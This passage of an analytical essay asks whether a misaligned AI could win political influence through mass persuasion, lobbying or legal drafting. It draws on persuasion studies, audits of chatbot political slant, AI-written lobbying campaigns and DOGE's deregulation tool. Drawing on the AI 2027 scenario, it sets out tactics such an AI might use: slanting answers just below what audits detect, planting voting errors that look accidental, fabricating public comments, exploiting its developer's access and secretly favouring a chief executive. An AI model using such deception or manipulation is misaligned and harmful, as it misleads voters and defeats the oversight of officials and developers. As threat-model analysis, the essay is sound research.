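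A misaligned AI would first have to get people to talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated what that would cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, the earlier Yale study in which chatbots did no better than human persuaders. In its first experiment, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points a month later. The researchers took the 5 points as the lasting effect and used it to calculate the cost per persuaded voter.

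For video advertisements, the researchers assumed that only 1% of the lasting effect would survive outside a survey, where people are less attentive. That works out to one persuaded voter per 2,000 views, or $100 per persuaded voter at 5 cents per view. For chatbots, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. They got 55 conversations for $199.74, or $3.68 each including computing. If the chatbot kept its full 5-point effect, that comes to $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people a dollar to talk lowered the figure to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific lowered it to $48.

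Chatbots look cheaper than advertising in these figures only because the researchers reduced the effect of the advertisements so heavily. They assumed that 1% of the effect would survive in the real world, which was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked. The median estimate was 14%, which would put advertising at about $7 per persuaded voter. It is fair to discount advertisements somewhat more than chatbots, because someone who chooses to chat is at least attentive. Still, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, and they found that people who arrived through Meta engaged less than the paid participants on Prolific.

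Cost was also a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people who would talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering a dollar, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, which is less than 1%. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. Newer models are more persuasive than the ones they tested, but that makes no difference to people who never start a conversation.

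Campaigns in the 2026 American midterms ran into much the same problem when they used AI to text voters. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, had sent more than 3 million messages, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. That is a response rate of a little over 1%. The figures come from the firm and don't measure whether anybody voted differently. One candidate who used the technology, Ace Parsi of West Virginia, describes himself as "personally pretty against AI" and wants to block data centres that local people have not agreed to. A misaligned AI would therefore have to expect its opponents to use chatbots to argue against it.

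### An assistant that shades its answers

An AI that people already consult doesn't need to advertise to reach them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, and that some of those conversations are about politics. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), a West Virginian spends hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, which tells him that it shouldn't try to manipulate his political views.

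In October 2026, the Pew Research Center found that only 8% of American adults had so far used a chatbot for information about that year's elections, according to *دراسة أميركية* ("An American study"), a report in the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The same article describes a Yale experiment with about 2,500 people who already used chatbots every week. Of these, 36% asked for help choosing a Senate candidate. When they had explained their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

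An assistant could influence these people without openly taking a side, by choosing which facts to mention, which objections to raise and which candidate to describe first. Owners of AI systems could use them in the same way, and Myers and Rosenbluth report that some chatbots, including Elon Musk's Grok, have explicitly sought to reflect their owners' views.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's political slant affects the people who talk to it. They first asked 43 models to vote on bills and court cases and to answer survey questions. Models that looked moderate overall often gave answers that cancelled out, more liberal than those of strong Democrats on one topic and more conservative than those of strong Republicans on another. The researchers then randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy issue with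 a model. Models told to argue for one side moved opinions by more than 10 percentage points compared with the same models without that instruction. The uninstructed models had no detectable effect, and the data ruled out even the smallest effect that the researchers had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

The voice experiment by Frantzi and colleagues did find a small shift when nobody had assigned the model a position, so a model's default slant may sometimes matter. But on the present evidence it matters much less than deliberate advocacy. A misaligned AI would probably want a slant between the two, strong enough to persuade people but weak enough to escape notice. Aldahoul and colleagues compared open advocacy with no instruction, so they didn't test how well such a slant would work.

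Even a weak slant could add up if enough people used the assistant. Suppose half of all adults relied on one that kept their opinion on some issue shifted 2 points in the same direction. The national average would move by 1 point, almost as much as if 10% of adults had just talked to an openly persuasive AI. The effect could also last as long as people kept using the assistant.

Current assistants' habit of reinforcing their users' views would make it harder to shift public opinion in one direction. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that pushes people further in the direction they already lean. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, counts this hardening of existing views among AI's main dangers to democracy. If an assistant pushed left-wing users further left and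 right-wing users further right, average opinion might hardly change. A misaligned AI that wanted to move everyone the same way would have to disagree with many of its users, and Aldahoul and colleagues found that people's views shifted less when a model argued against their own party.

### Would anyone notice?

Outside researchers can already detect small differences in how a chatbot answers political questions. For *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026), Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy recruited ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races, 160 before the midterms and 167 afterwards. A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user switched on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats)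 to +3 (favours the Republicans).

Switching the memory on changed the answers by more than they normally varied from one run to the next, a difference of 0.16 standard deviations. The personalised answers leaned slightly towards the user's own party, although after the election this lean was too small to rule out chance. Princeton CITP also noticed sudden changes in ChatGPT, which named a better-matching candidate in 2 of 576 answers before the election and in 34 of 616 afterwards, mostly Democrats. Before the election, 78% of its answers to people seeking voting advice cited an official source of voting information, and afterwards none did.

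These rates are far below the 79% in the Yale experiment, probably because the Princeton questions followed a script and mentioned only one priority, while the Yale participants could explain themselves at length. An audit of single questions can therefore miss what an assistant does later in a conversation.

The method has other gaps. Its scale runs from Democrat to Republican, so it would not register answers that made AI regulation look pointless to voters in both parties. The judges are also AI models, so they might share the slant they are supposed to detect. The method's major advantage is that the questions come from real users' accounts, which makes it harder for an AI to recognise that it is being tested and behave better because of it.

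False statements are easier to catch than slanted ones. In October 2026 the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 5.9% of the answers about how to vote contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude, for example, gave one Michigan district registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, replied that some safeguards may have been inactive in part of the test. A misaligned AI could use such errors to keep selected voters at home without changing anyone's mind, and each error would look like an ordinary mistake. But anyone can check a date, and a pattern of errors that affected only one group would be hard to explain as accidental. A one-sided choice of true facts would pass the same check and, as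 Rand says in Waldron's article, could still mislead by omission.

### Would governments follow?

Moving public opinion by a few points would help the AI only if governments do what the public wants, and often they don't. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues note that policy tends to follow power, citing a 2014 study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens and Page compared what Americans wanted on 1,779 proposed policy changes with what the government then did. Once they accounted for what affluent citizens and organised interest groups wanted, the average citizen's wishes made almost no difference. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43% of the time.

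Other political scientists have objected that middle-income and affluent Americans want the same thing on most questions, so the public often gets its way even if politicians are listening to the affluent. That affects how democratic the system looks, but it makes little difference to an AI choosing whom to persuade, because changing ordinary voters' opinions would still achieve little if those opinions have little influence of their own.

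Similarly, in the AI 2027 scenario, most Americans want to negotiate a treaty with China, but the President sides with OpenBrain, so Agent-5 doesn't need to persuade the public. A critic who relies on public opinion to stop a misaligned AI needs to explain why the President would give way to it. The scenario's decisive months fall between October 2027 and early 2028, before the next presidential vote, so fear of losing that election might not be enough.

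Public opinion matters more in the slowdown ending, where it helps turn the committee's vote against Agent-4. So a modest shift in opinion could matter when a decision is already close. The committee would be responding to what it believed the public wanted, and an AI could try to distort that belief, for example by fabricating public comments.

Political systems also tend to leave policy as it is, which favours whoever wants to block a change. In autumn 2027, OpenBrain is already using Agent-4, so its opponents need someone to order a halt. The AI could get what it wants if the public is merely divided or distracted, which is much easier to achieve than public agreement. By 2028 it needs special economic zones and exemptions from the rules, so from then on the status quo favours its opponents.

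By then, some of those opponents might be in the unemployed crowds that Alberto Romero expects in the streets. We can infer little about them from the persuasion experiments, in which participants rated policy statements or candidates. None of the experiments tested whether a chatbot could calm people who had just lost their jobs to AI.

Persuading the public is therefore an inefficient way for an AI to get a decision quickly. The AI would have to reach millions of people, renew the effect as it faded, and then depend on politicians to respond. By contrast, the Oversight Committee in AI 2027 has ten members, all of whom already work with the AI's developer.

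## Can AI lobby officials better than human lobbyists do?

Lobbying means trying to influence officials' decisions, either by dealing with the officials directly or by getting other people to contact them. Persuasion is only part of it. Lobbyists spend much of their time with officials who already agree with them, which would be a waste if their job were mainly to change minds.

The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff explained this habit in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). A legislator may care about dozens of issues but has the time and staff to work seriously on only a few. A lobbyist therefore finds a legislator who shares the client's aims, then does free work for that office, such as analysing a policy, finding out which colleagues are wavering or preparing a speech. This help lets the legislator do far more to advance the opinions he or she already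 holds.

Lobbyists also signal public opinion to officials by organising letters, calls and visits from constituents. An official who hears from hundreds of voters about an obscure rule may decide that supporting it would be risky. Both services depend on access, since a briefing or a letter achieves nothing unless somebody in the office pays attention to it.

An AI could therefore outdo human lobbyists without being more eloquent. It would need to do more of the free work or produce more convincing signals, and still get officials to listen.

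### How much lobbying achieves

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington. After four years, policy had not changed on about six in ten of them. The side with more money and staff was only slightly more likely to get its way. One reason is the status quo advantage. People who want a change have to get it past every veto point, while their opponents need to win at only one.

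Money may still matter more than this result suggests. Existing policy reflects the victories of earlier lobbyists, so a rich industry may be paying mainly to keep the favorable policies it has.

Such studies can't easily isolate the effect of a single lobbying effort, because lobbyists choose officials they expect to succeed with. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer avoided this problem in *The Limits of Lobbying* by working with interest groups in two American state legislatures and randomly choosing which legislators the groups would lobby. None of their four experiments found a detectable effect. Because legislatures are small, the experiments could have missed a modest effect, but they should have detected one if skilled lobbyists routinely changed legislators' minds.

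Showing legislators what their constituents think has worked better. Daniel Bergan's *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009) found that an email campaign raised New Hampshire legislators' support for a smoke-free workplace bill by roughly 20 percentage points. In New Mexico, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson sent some legislators the results of a poll in their own districts about a spending proposal. Those legislators then voted more in line with local opinion than colleagues who received nothing (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011).

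Donating to campaigns helps people get meetings with officials. *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman, 2016) describes an experiment in which a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Everyone who wanted to attend had donated to campaigns, but only some of the requests, chosen at random, mentioned this. Senior people in the office were available three to four times as often when the request mentioned the donations.

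Personal connections are valuable too. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost an average of 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. They still knew as much about policy, so clients must have been paying largely for the connection.

### What AI makes cheap

| What a lobbyist offers | Does AI make it cheap? |
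|---|---|
| Information and forecasts | Yes. A model can prepare a separate briefing for every official, at any hour |
| Free staff work | Yes, although somebody in the office still has to check it and take responsibility |
| Letters from constituents | The writing costs almost nothing, but real constituents still have to agree to sign |
| Access | No. Officials decide whom they meet, and they favour donors and people they know |
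| Relationships and a reputation for reliability | Only slowly, since an official has to see the advice turn out well |
| Money and votes | No. An AI cannot legally donate or vote |

Free work is valuable to officials with few staff, and many American state legislators have hardly any. But Hall and Deardorff's reasoning implies that it mostly makes existing allies more effective. In petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI similarly raised signing mainly among people who already supported the cause.

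An AI can also use its developer's access to officials, as Agent-5 uses OpenBrain's in the AI 2027 scenario. Real AI companies employ lobbyists and spend heavily on elections. A misaligned AI inside such a company could write the briefings and plan the meetings while human employees provided the access, as long as they believed they were serving the company.

### AI-written letters to legislators

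In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, political scientists at Cornell University, tested the cheapest kind of AI lobbying, which is email. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Student assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, taxes and policing. The researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's best language model at the time, on these letters and had it write new ones. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by the students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators. They measured how often the legislators replied, assuming that a busy office would ignore a clearly robotic message.

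The legislators replied to GPT-3's emails only about 2 percentage points less often than to the students'. The two reply rates were virtually identical on gun control and health policy. GPT-3's rate was slightly higher on education, though that difference could be due to chance, and about 4 points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

One of the AI's letters introduced its author as Rebecca Johnson, "a single father raising a daughter", which made at least one legislator suspicious. Others lacked the local details that a real constituent would mention. A current model would be much less likely to make the first mistake, and it could look up the local details.

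The students could not have been constituents of 7,200 different legislators either. The experiment therefore shows that offices often fail to recognise invented constituents, whether a person or a machine writes the letter. It does not show that the letters changed anything, because a reply may be only a courtesy and Kreps and Kriner did not measure votes. Since then, no comparable experiment seems to have used a current model or measured officials' decisions.

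AI does remove one way of catching a mass campaign, which is to look for repeated text. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Kreps and Kriner recall that an organised campaign against it generated more than 8 million comments, while one student who favoured it used a script to generate 7 million. The manipulation was easy to see because only 6% of the 21.7 million comments were unique and seven texts accounted for 38% of the total, but a language model could have made every comment different.

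### The South Coast air quality vote

A campaign in California has become the standard example of AI lobbying, although it is unclear whether AI wrote any of its letters. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. After nearly two years of work, its staff proposed two rules to reduce sales of gas furnaces and water heaters. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the rules would set targets for electric heat pumps to make up 30% of heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and charge manufacturers $50 to $500 for each gas appliance sold. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

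In June 2025 Southern California's air board rejected proposed pollution rules by 7 votes to 5 and sent them back to a committee. The board usually receives a handful of comments on an item, but more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules arrived through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Eight months later, the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) reported that Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had used CiviClick to run the campaign. Klink is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the local gas utility. He did not answer questions about who had paid for the campaign.

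The district's staff had become suspicious of the emails. One message thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written, and several came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names. Takemura reports that staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

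The district rightly considers these responses too few to support a conclusion about the whole batch. People who had never heard of the campaign might have been especially likely to complain, or to ignore an unexpected email from an air pollution agency. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) accurately states that a majority of those who responded had not sent the comments, but that majority was three people.

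Chazz Clevinger, CiviClick's chief executive, contacted the Los Angeles Times after it published the story and said that AI had not written this campaign's letters, although other clients were using the tool. He suggested that the three people might have forgotten. He cited confidentiality agreements and would not explain how the company had generated the comments or found the senders. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. No public evidence settles whether AI wrote the letters.

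Clevinger had earlier told a trade magazine that the campaign approached more than half a million people from the company's database of advocates. If all the messages were genuine, about 4% of those people responded. That is well above the roughly 1% who answered the AI-written campaign texts in 2026, but believable for people who had taken part in advocacy before.

Supporters of the rules name another firm, Swing Strategies of Sacramento, alongside CiviClick. They used public records to build a searchable database of the comments, *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, and attribute the vast majority of the comments in it to bulk submissions by political firms.

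### Did the emails decide the vote?

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. Klink went further, saying in a sponsored magazine article that CiviClick had made "the ultimate difference". But Klink and CiviClick both sell such campaigns and gain from a reputation for winning. Supporters of the rules also have a reason to blame the emails, because blaming them implies that the board would otherwise have agreed with the supporters. The district's spokeswoman would not say whether the campaign had affected the result.

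The board faced pressure from several other sources. Klink said his wider campaign had mobilised almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups against the rules. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of the original newspaper report, adds that the local US Attorney had threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances. In 2023, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, and many opponents worried about cost, which was also the reason board member Janet Nguyen gave for voting no.

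Two of the seven members who voted no would have had to vote yes for the rules to pass. Bergan's experiment in New Hampshire makes it plausible that thousands of emails could sway two people, but nobody has shown that these emails did.

A smaller campaign targeted San Francisco Bay Area regulators who were considering when to enforce a rule against gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a business group, the Bay Area Council, paid a software company that uses AI to send the regulators at least 85 letters. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had not written the letters attributed to them. The group denies that AI was used. The regulators' staff recommended a year's delay and the group claimed victory, though it is unclear whether the letters contributed. Chevron, a member of the Council, gave it about $150,000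 during the quarter of the campaign, but neither organisation would say what the money was for.

### What officials did about it

Environmental groups asked California's attorney general and the Los Angeles district attorney to investigate the South Coast campaign. Twenty-two state and local officials then asked the attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both campaigns, according to the Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*. Takemura reported in March 2026 that no formal investigation had begun, and a later Los Angeles Times article, *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026), mentions none.

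The legislature acted faster, passing Senate Bill 1159, which prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. Agencies no longer have to treat messages from bots as messages from people, and they may use tools to check who is behind a submission. People can still use AI to improve their own letters. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records votes of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate. Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sheppard's *California Government Access Law Amendments* (2026).

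If CiviClick's denial is true, this ban would not have applied to its campaign, because the ban covers only deception that uses AI. The company supports the law and says it already complies.

A fine would not deter a misaligned AI, but the AI would have to deal with officials who no longer trust large numbers of letters. Kreps and Kriner expected legislators to rely more on polls and public meetings as fake letters became easier to produce. An endorsement from a donor or an old colleague would then count for more by comparison, and AI does not make those easy to get. The Bay Area regulators have already said they may replace emailed comments with a website that makes senders easier to verify.

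But this adjustment takes time. The newspaper exposed the South Coast campaign eight months after the vote, and the law will take effect almost 19 months after the vote. An AI that needed to deceive officials only once could accept being found out the following year.

### Would the skill of the best human politicians be enough?

The South Coast campaign used ordinary lobbying methods. In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 is far better at politics than any consultant, and people who take the scenario seriously disagree about how much difference that would make.

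Alex Kastner has written a variation on the scenario in which Agent-5 is secretly loyal to OpenBrain's chief executive and gradually brings him to power. It hampers his opponents a little and slants the media it controls slightly in his favour, never enough for anyone to notice. Meanwhile, the chief executive takes credit for many of the benefits that AI brings. Kastner originally planned to write about a military coup, but decided that an AI capable of one would probably have gentler methods available. He also gave the AI no power to hack people's minds. In his scenario, an AI with the political skill of the best humans could succeed if it also had full information about everyone involved.

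One reader guessed that such subtle manipulation could multiply the odds of the executive becoming dictator by at most about ten. After learning that AI 2027 rates Agent-5 as "wildly superhuman" at politics, the reader kept this estimate only for weaker AIs and gave Agent-5 a better than even chance of success. The reader also knew of people who doubt both that near-magical political ability would arrive in the first few years of very rapid AI progress and that it would be as useful as Kastner supposes.

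How much a tenfold increase in the odds matters depends on the starting point. It would raise a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruling the world to roughly 1 in 100. It would raise a 40% chance of winning a committee vote to about 87%, because odds of 2 to 3 would become 20 to 3. This is only an illustration, since the reader was guessing, and about a takeover rather than a single vote. But it shows how someone could doubt Kastner's whole scenario and still expect the AI to win the vote in the Oversight Committee, where two members can decide the outcome.

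Another participant in the discussion defended Kastner by comparing Agent-5's huge number of copies to a million robots. One robot would have to fight impossibly well to defeat an army, but a million might do it with merely expert skill. The analogy is weaker for a committee of ten, because a million robots can fight at the same time, whereas a committee member can listen to only one adviser at a time. The extra copies would be useful mainly before the meeting, for reading documents, predicting objections and working out a compromise that each member might accept.

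Full information could matter more than the number of copies. Personal details added little to the AI's persuasiveness in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, but the participants had nothing to trade. A lobbyist wants to know what an official fears and would accept in exchange for a vote. Agent-5 can learn this about OpenBrain's leaders from the company's messages. It would know less about members of the government until they began to use it, and nothing about unrecorded conversations.

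Kastner's AI also has an advantage that a misaligned AI might lose. It works for a rich and well-connected man who wants it to succeed, so it has his money, contacts and access to officials. Agent-5 in the original scenario has this help only while OpenBrain's leaders think its advice serves them. During that time, it could probably lobby better than any human firm, because it would have the same access and far more capacity for research and staff work. That might well be enough to win a close vote to let OpenBrain carry on as before. New economic zones and exemptions from existing law would be harder to win, because the status quo advantage would work against it.

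## Can AI speed up lawmaking and litigation by doing the drafting?

Before a government can create an economic zone or exempt a factory from a rule, someone has to write the law, order or permit. Language models write quickly and cheaply, so drafting is the easiest to imagine of the four routes around institutional friction. In principle, an AI could produce a bill, its justification, replies to critics and the court filings in one afternoon. The time saved depends on how much of the delay comes from writing.

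### Where writing is the bottleneck

| Stage | What takes the time | Does faster writing help? |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Reading statutes, studies and earlier rules | Yes, if the material already exists on paper |
| Drafting | Writing the text and the reasons for it | Yes, more than anywhere else |
| Legal review | Checking the text against existing law, and finding someone to answer for it | Partly. AI can search for conflicts, but a lawyer still has to check what it finds |
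| Negotiation | Finding terms that enough people accept | A little, when a deal is close and only the wording is missing |
| Adoption | Votes, signatures and required procedure | Hardly at all |
| Challenge | Public objections before a decision is final, lawsuits afterwards | Yes, but for both sides |

Congress already has plenty of draft legislation. Its members introduced more than 15,000 bills in 2023 and 2024, and fewer than 300 became law. State legislators with few staff could get free drafts long before chatbots existed. In 2019 *USA Today* and its partners found that over eight years legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from models written by interest groups. About 2,100 passed. The rest presumably failed for lack of votes, since they had already been drafted.

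Regulations are different because writing and reading take up much of the staff's time. An American agency that wants to make or repeal a rule generally has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the significant ones and give reasons that will hold up in court. The explanation can run to hundreds of pages. So it makes sense that governments have tried AI mainly on regulations.

### The plan to delete 100,000 rules

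The most ambitious attempt came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led in early 2025. According to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which summarises a July 2025 *Washington Post* investigation, DOGE's "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" was meant to review about 200,000 federal regulations and mark around 100,000 for deletion by January 2026. DOGE had already used it at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) to decide on 1,083 regulatory sections in under two weeks.

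Under the plan described in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, the AI would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule, attorneys would review the recommendations, and agency staff would decide. According to slides that HUD (2026) released, the software would also sort hundreds of thousands of public comments by argument within minutes. Staff would then pick the arguments that belonged in the final rule, edit the text and submit it.

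DOGE claimed that reviewing more than 100,000 comments would take 2.4 hours instead of 36, or 93% less time. A former Labor Department official told FedScoop that the 36-hour figure was "wildly incorrect", because this work often took weeks even on rules the department wanted out quickly. DOGE more likely left out a good part of the reviewers' work than underestimated how much time could be saved.

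The surge of deregulatory actions that DOGE had predicted for the autumn of 2025 had "yet to materialize" after that season ended, according to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. *Regulatory Reform Results for Fiscal Year 2025*, the administration's own count for the year to September 2025, lists 646 deregulatory actions, of which 218 changed the Code of Federal Regulations. That is far below DOGE's target of 100,000, though the numbers are not directly comparable because one action can delete many provisions. It is also unclear how many of the 218 involved AI. FedScoop's source could not tell whether HUD had written or repealed any rule on the tool's recommendation.

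The plan's choice of default could matter more than its speed. DOGE's instructions to HUD made elimination "the default case", and employees who disagreed had to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet. An existing rule normally has the advantage of being the status quo, but DOGE reversed that inside the agency. To review 1,083 sections in two weeks, employees would have had to check more than 100 every working day, and tired reviewers let the default stand. A misaligned AI that wrote the first recommendation would benefit from this arrangement, even if the formal process outside the agency took as long as ever.

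Ohio and Virginia have tried something similar. *AI in Government*, an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, calls the aims of these projects explicitly ideological. Ohio's government said in 2024 that AI had helped it remove about two million words from the state's administrative code. People chose what to cut, and much of it was outdated or duplicated text that few would fight to keep. Virginia's governor ordered an AI review of the state's regulations in July 2025, but his office said agencies had already removed more than a quarter of their regulatory requirements.

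### A draft rule in 20 minutes

The US Department of Transportation (DOT) went further and planned to have AI write new rules. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 employees that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, ProPublica reported. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said "we want good enough." He wanted to get from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, because he said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to produce one with Gemini.

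Zerzan's 30 days end when the draft goes to the White House office that reviews regulations. Public comment, the final decision and any lawsuit come after that. In the demonstration, Gemini used a few keywords to produce something that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the actual text of the rule. Staff came away thinking that their future job was to proofread. A staffer said AI had already drafted one rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, which was still unpublished at the time.

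The department has fewer people left to do the proofreading, having lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes the whole administration as working against itself in this way, cutting staff while pursuing large regulatory goals and hoping that AI will fill the gap.

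By July 2026 the department's deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, was saying that AI was speeding up rulemaking by helping staff digest the tens of thousands of comments that complex rules attract, according to Smith (2026), in *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI*. The gain he described is in reading comments rather than drafting rules. The cut from 18 months to 18 weeks is for software, so it doesn't measure how quickly the department now issues rules.

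### Faster law in the Emirates, and a chatbot's ordinance in Brazil

The United Arab Emirates ought to be the best place to look for a speed-up, because its Federal National Council can advise on bills but cannot block them. There is less to negotiate, so drafting should account for a larger share of the delay. The government is building a system that would connect legislation with court rulings, public services and public opinion, find gaps in the law, and propose drafts for specialists to review. The government hopes to shorten the legislative cycle by up to 70%.

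In November 2026 the UAE still only hoped that AI would speed up its lawmaking. WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi sets out three pillars for legislating the unknown* (2026), from the state news agency, describes a system in development that leaves decisions to humans. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan reported that the government wanted to make the system available to public bodies, legislators and legal specialists the following year. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* (2026) records that in September the cabinet approved a separate set of 32 AI advisers, which analyse policies and legislation for ministers. The government's January 2026 white paper ranks coherence and clarity above "faster law", according to *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, a summary by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

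Laws written entirely by chatbots are still rare. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for stolen water meters. He submitted the result unchanged and told nobody where it came from until after all 36 councillors had voted for it. In the same year Barry Finegold, a state senator in Massachusetts, used ChatGPT to help write a bill to regulate such systems, but the bill did not become law. ChatGPT made both texts easy to draft, but the water-meter ordinance had the advantage that hardly anyone could object to it.

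In Rosário's experiment, three dozen politicians approved a text without asking who had written it, presumably because a colleague had put his name to it. An AI that drafts for a trusted official benefits from the same trust. Hiding something in a disputed bill would be harder, because opponents read every clause looking for a reason to vote no.

### How good is the work?

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) tested six models on 15 Romanian legislative proposals. Each model was given a description of each proposal and asked to write the official memorandum explaining why the change was needed. Another AI then compared the results with the real memoranda and scored them from 1 to 5. GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-chat and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged about 4.6, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0.

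The models did best on bills that implement European Union directives, which tend to come with standard justifications. They did worst on bills with a local political motive, such as one reserving money for a particular religious institution. For these, they made up plausible reasons from general templates. Claude Haiku 4.5 was good at finding the right kinds of argument but less good at details, and it sometimes invented article numbers or gave wrong dates.

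The 4.6 score is less impressive than it sounds because the judging AI never gave a mark below 3 and tended to prefer longer answers (r = 0.56), and the best models also wrote the longest answers. Explaining a bill is also easier than writing one that works. But stronger models have since replaced all six models tested, and the main weakness Lucau and Voicu found was ignorance of local politics, a problem that an AI with access to the sponsor's emails would not have.

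Researchers have tested AI more directly on lawyers' work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned law students to do six legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with a specialised legal tool called Vincent AI, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the tasks. Students using o1-preview also handed in some invented material, while those using Vincent AI made up about as much as students working alone. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared four AI products with lawyers on legal research questions, and the products scored 74–78% overall against the lawyers' 69%. These results are already old for the field, and current systems can do at least this well, so the quality of ordinary legal prose no longer looks like a serious obstacle.

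Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, call drafting perhaps the thing these models do best in policymaking, but they also want the output checked. Under their principles of control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency, officials should verify whatever the model produces against original sources, name a person who answers for each decision, and stay able to do the work without AI. This is guidance, and nobody has tested how it affects the quality of policy, but an office that followed it would lose part of the time it had saved. *Can AI make legal protection more affordable?*, a Gulf News opinion article, estimates that AI cuts a 60-minute legal task to 42 minutes before the lawyer verifies anything. At that rate, 18 minutes of checking would use up the whole saving.

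### Speed that courts take back

A government that saves time by not checking an AI's work may lose that time later. In 2025 two young DOGE employees fed descriptions of hundreds of National Endowment for the Humanities grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that ChatGPT flagged a study of the plastics industry's influence on city policy with no explanation beyond "#DEI", and a documentary about the Colfax Massacre because the event had affected Black civil rights. DOGE adopted the answers wholesale and used them to cancel more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026 a federal court ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

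The government argued that ChatGPT's answers merely provided context. The court replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. That criterion would have been unlawful if humans had applied it, so the case doesn't show that judges reject AI-assisted decisions as such. Using ChatGPT did leave a written record of the motive, which plaintiffs in discrimination cases seldom get.

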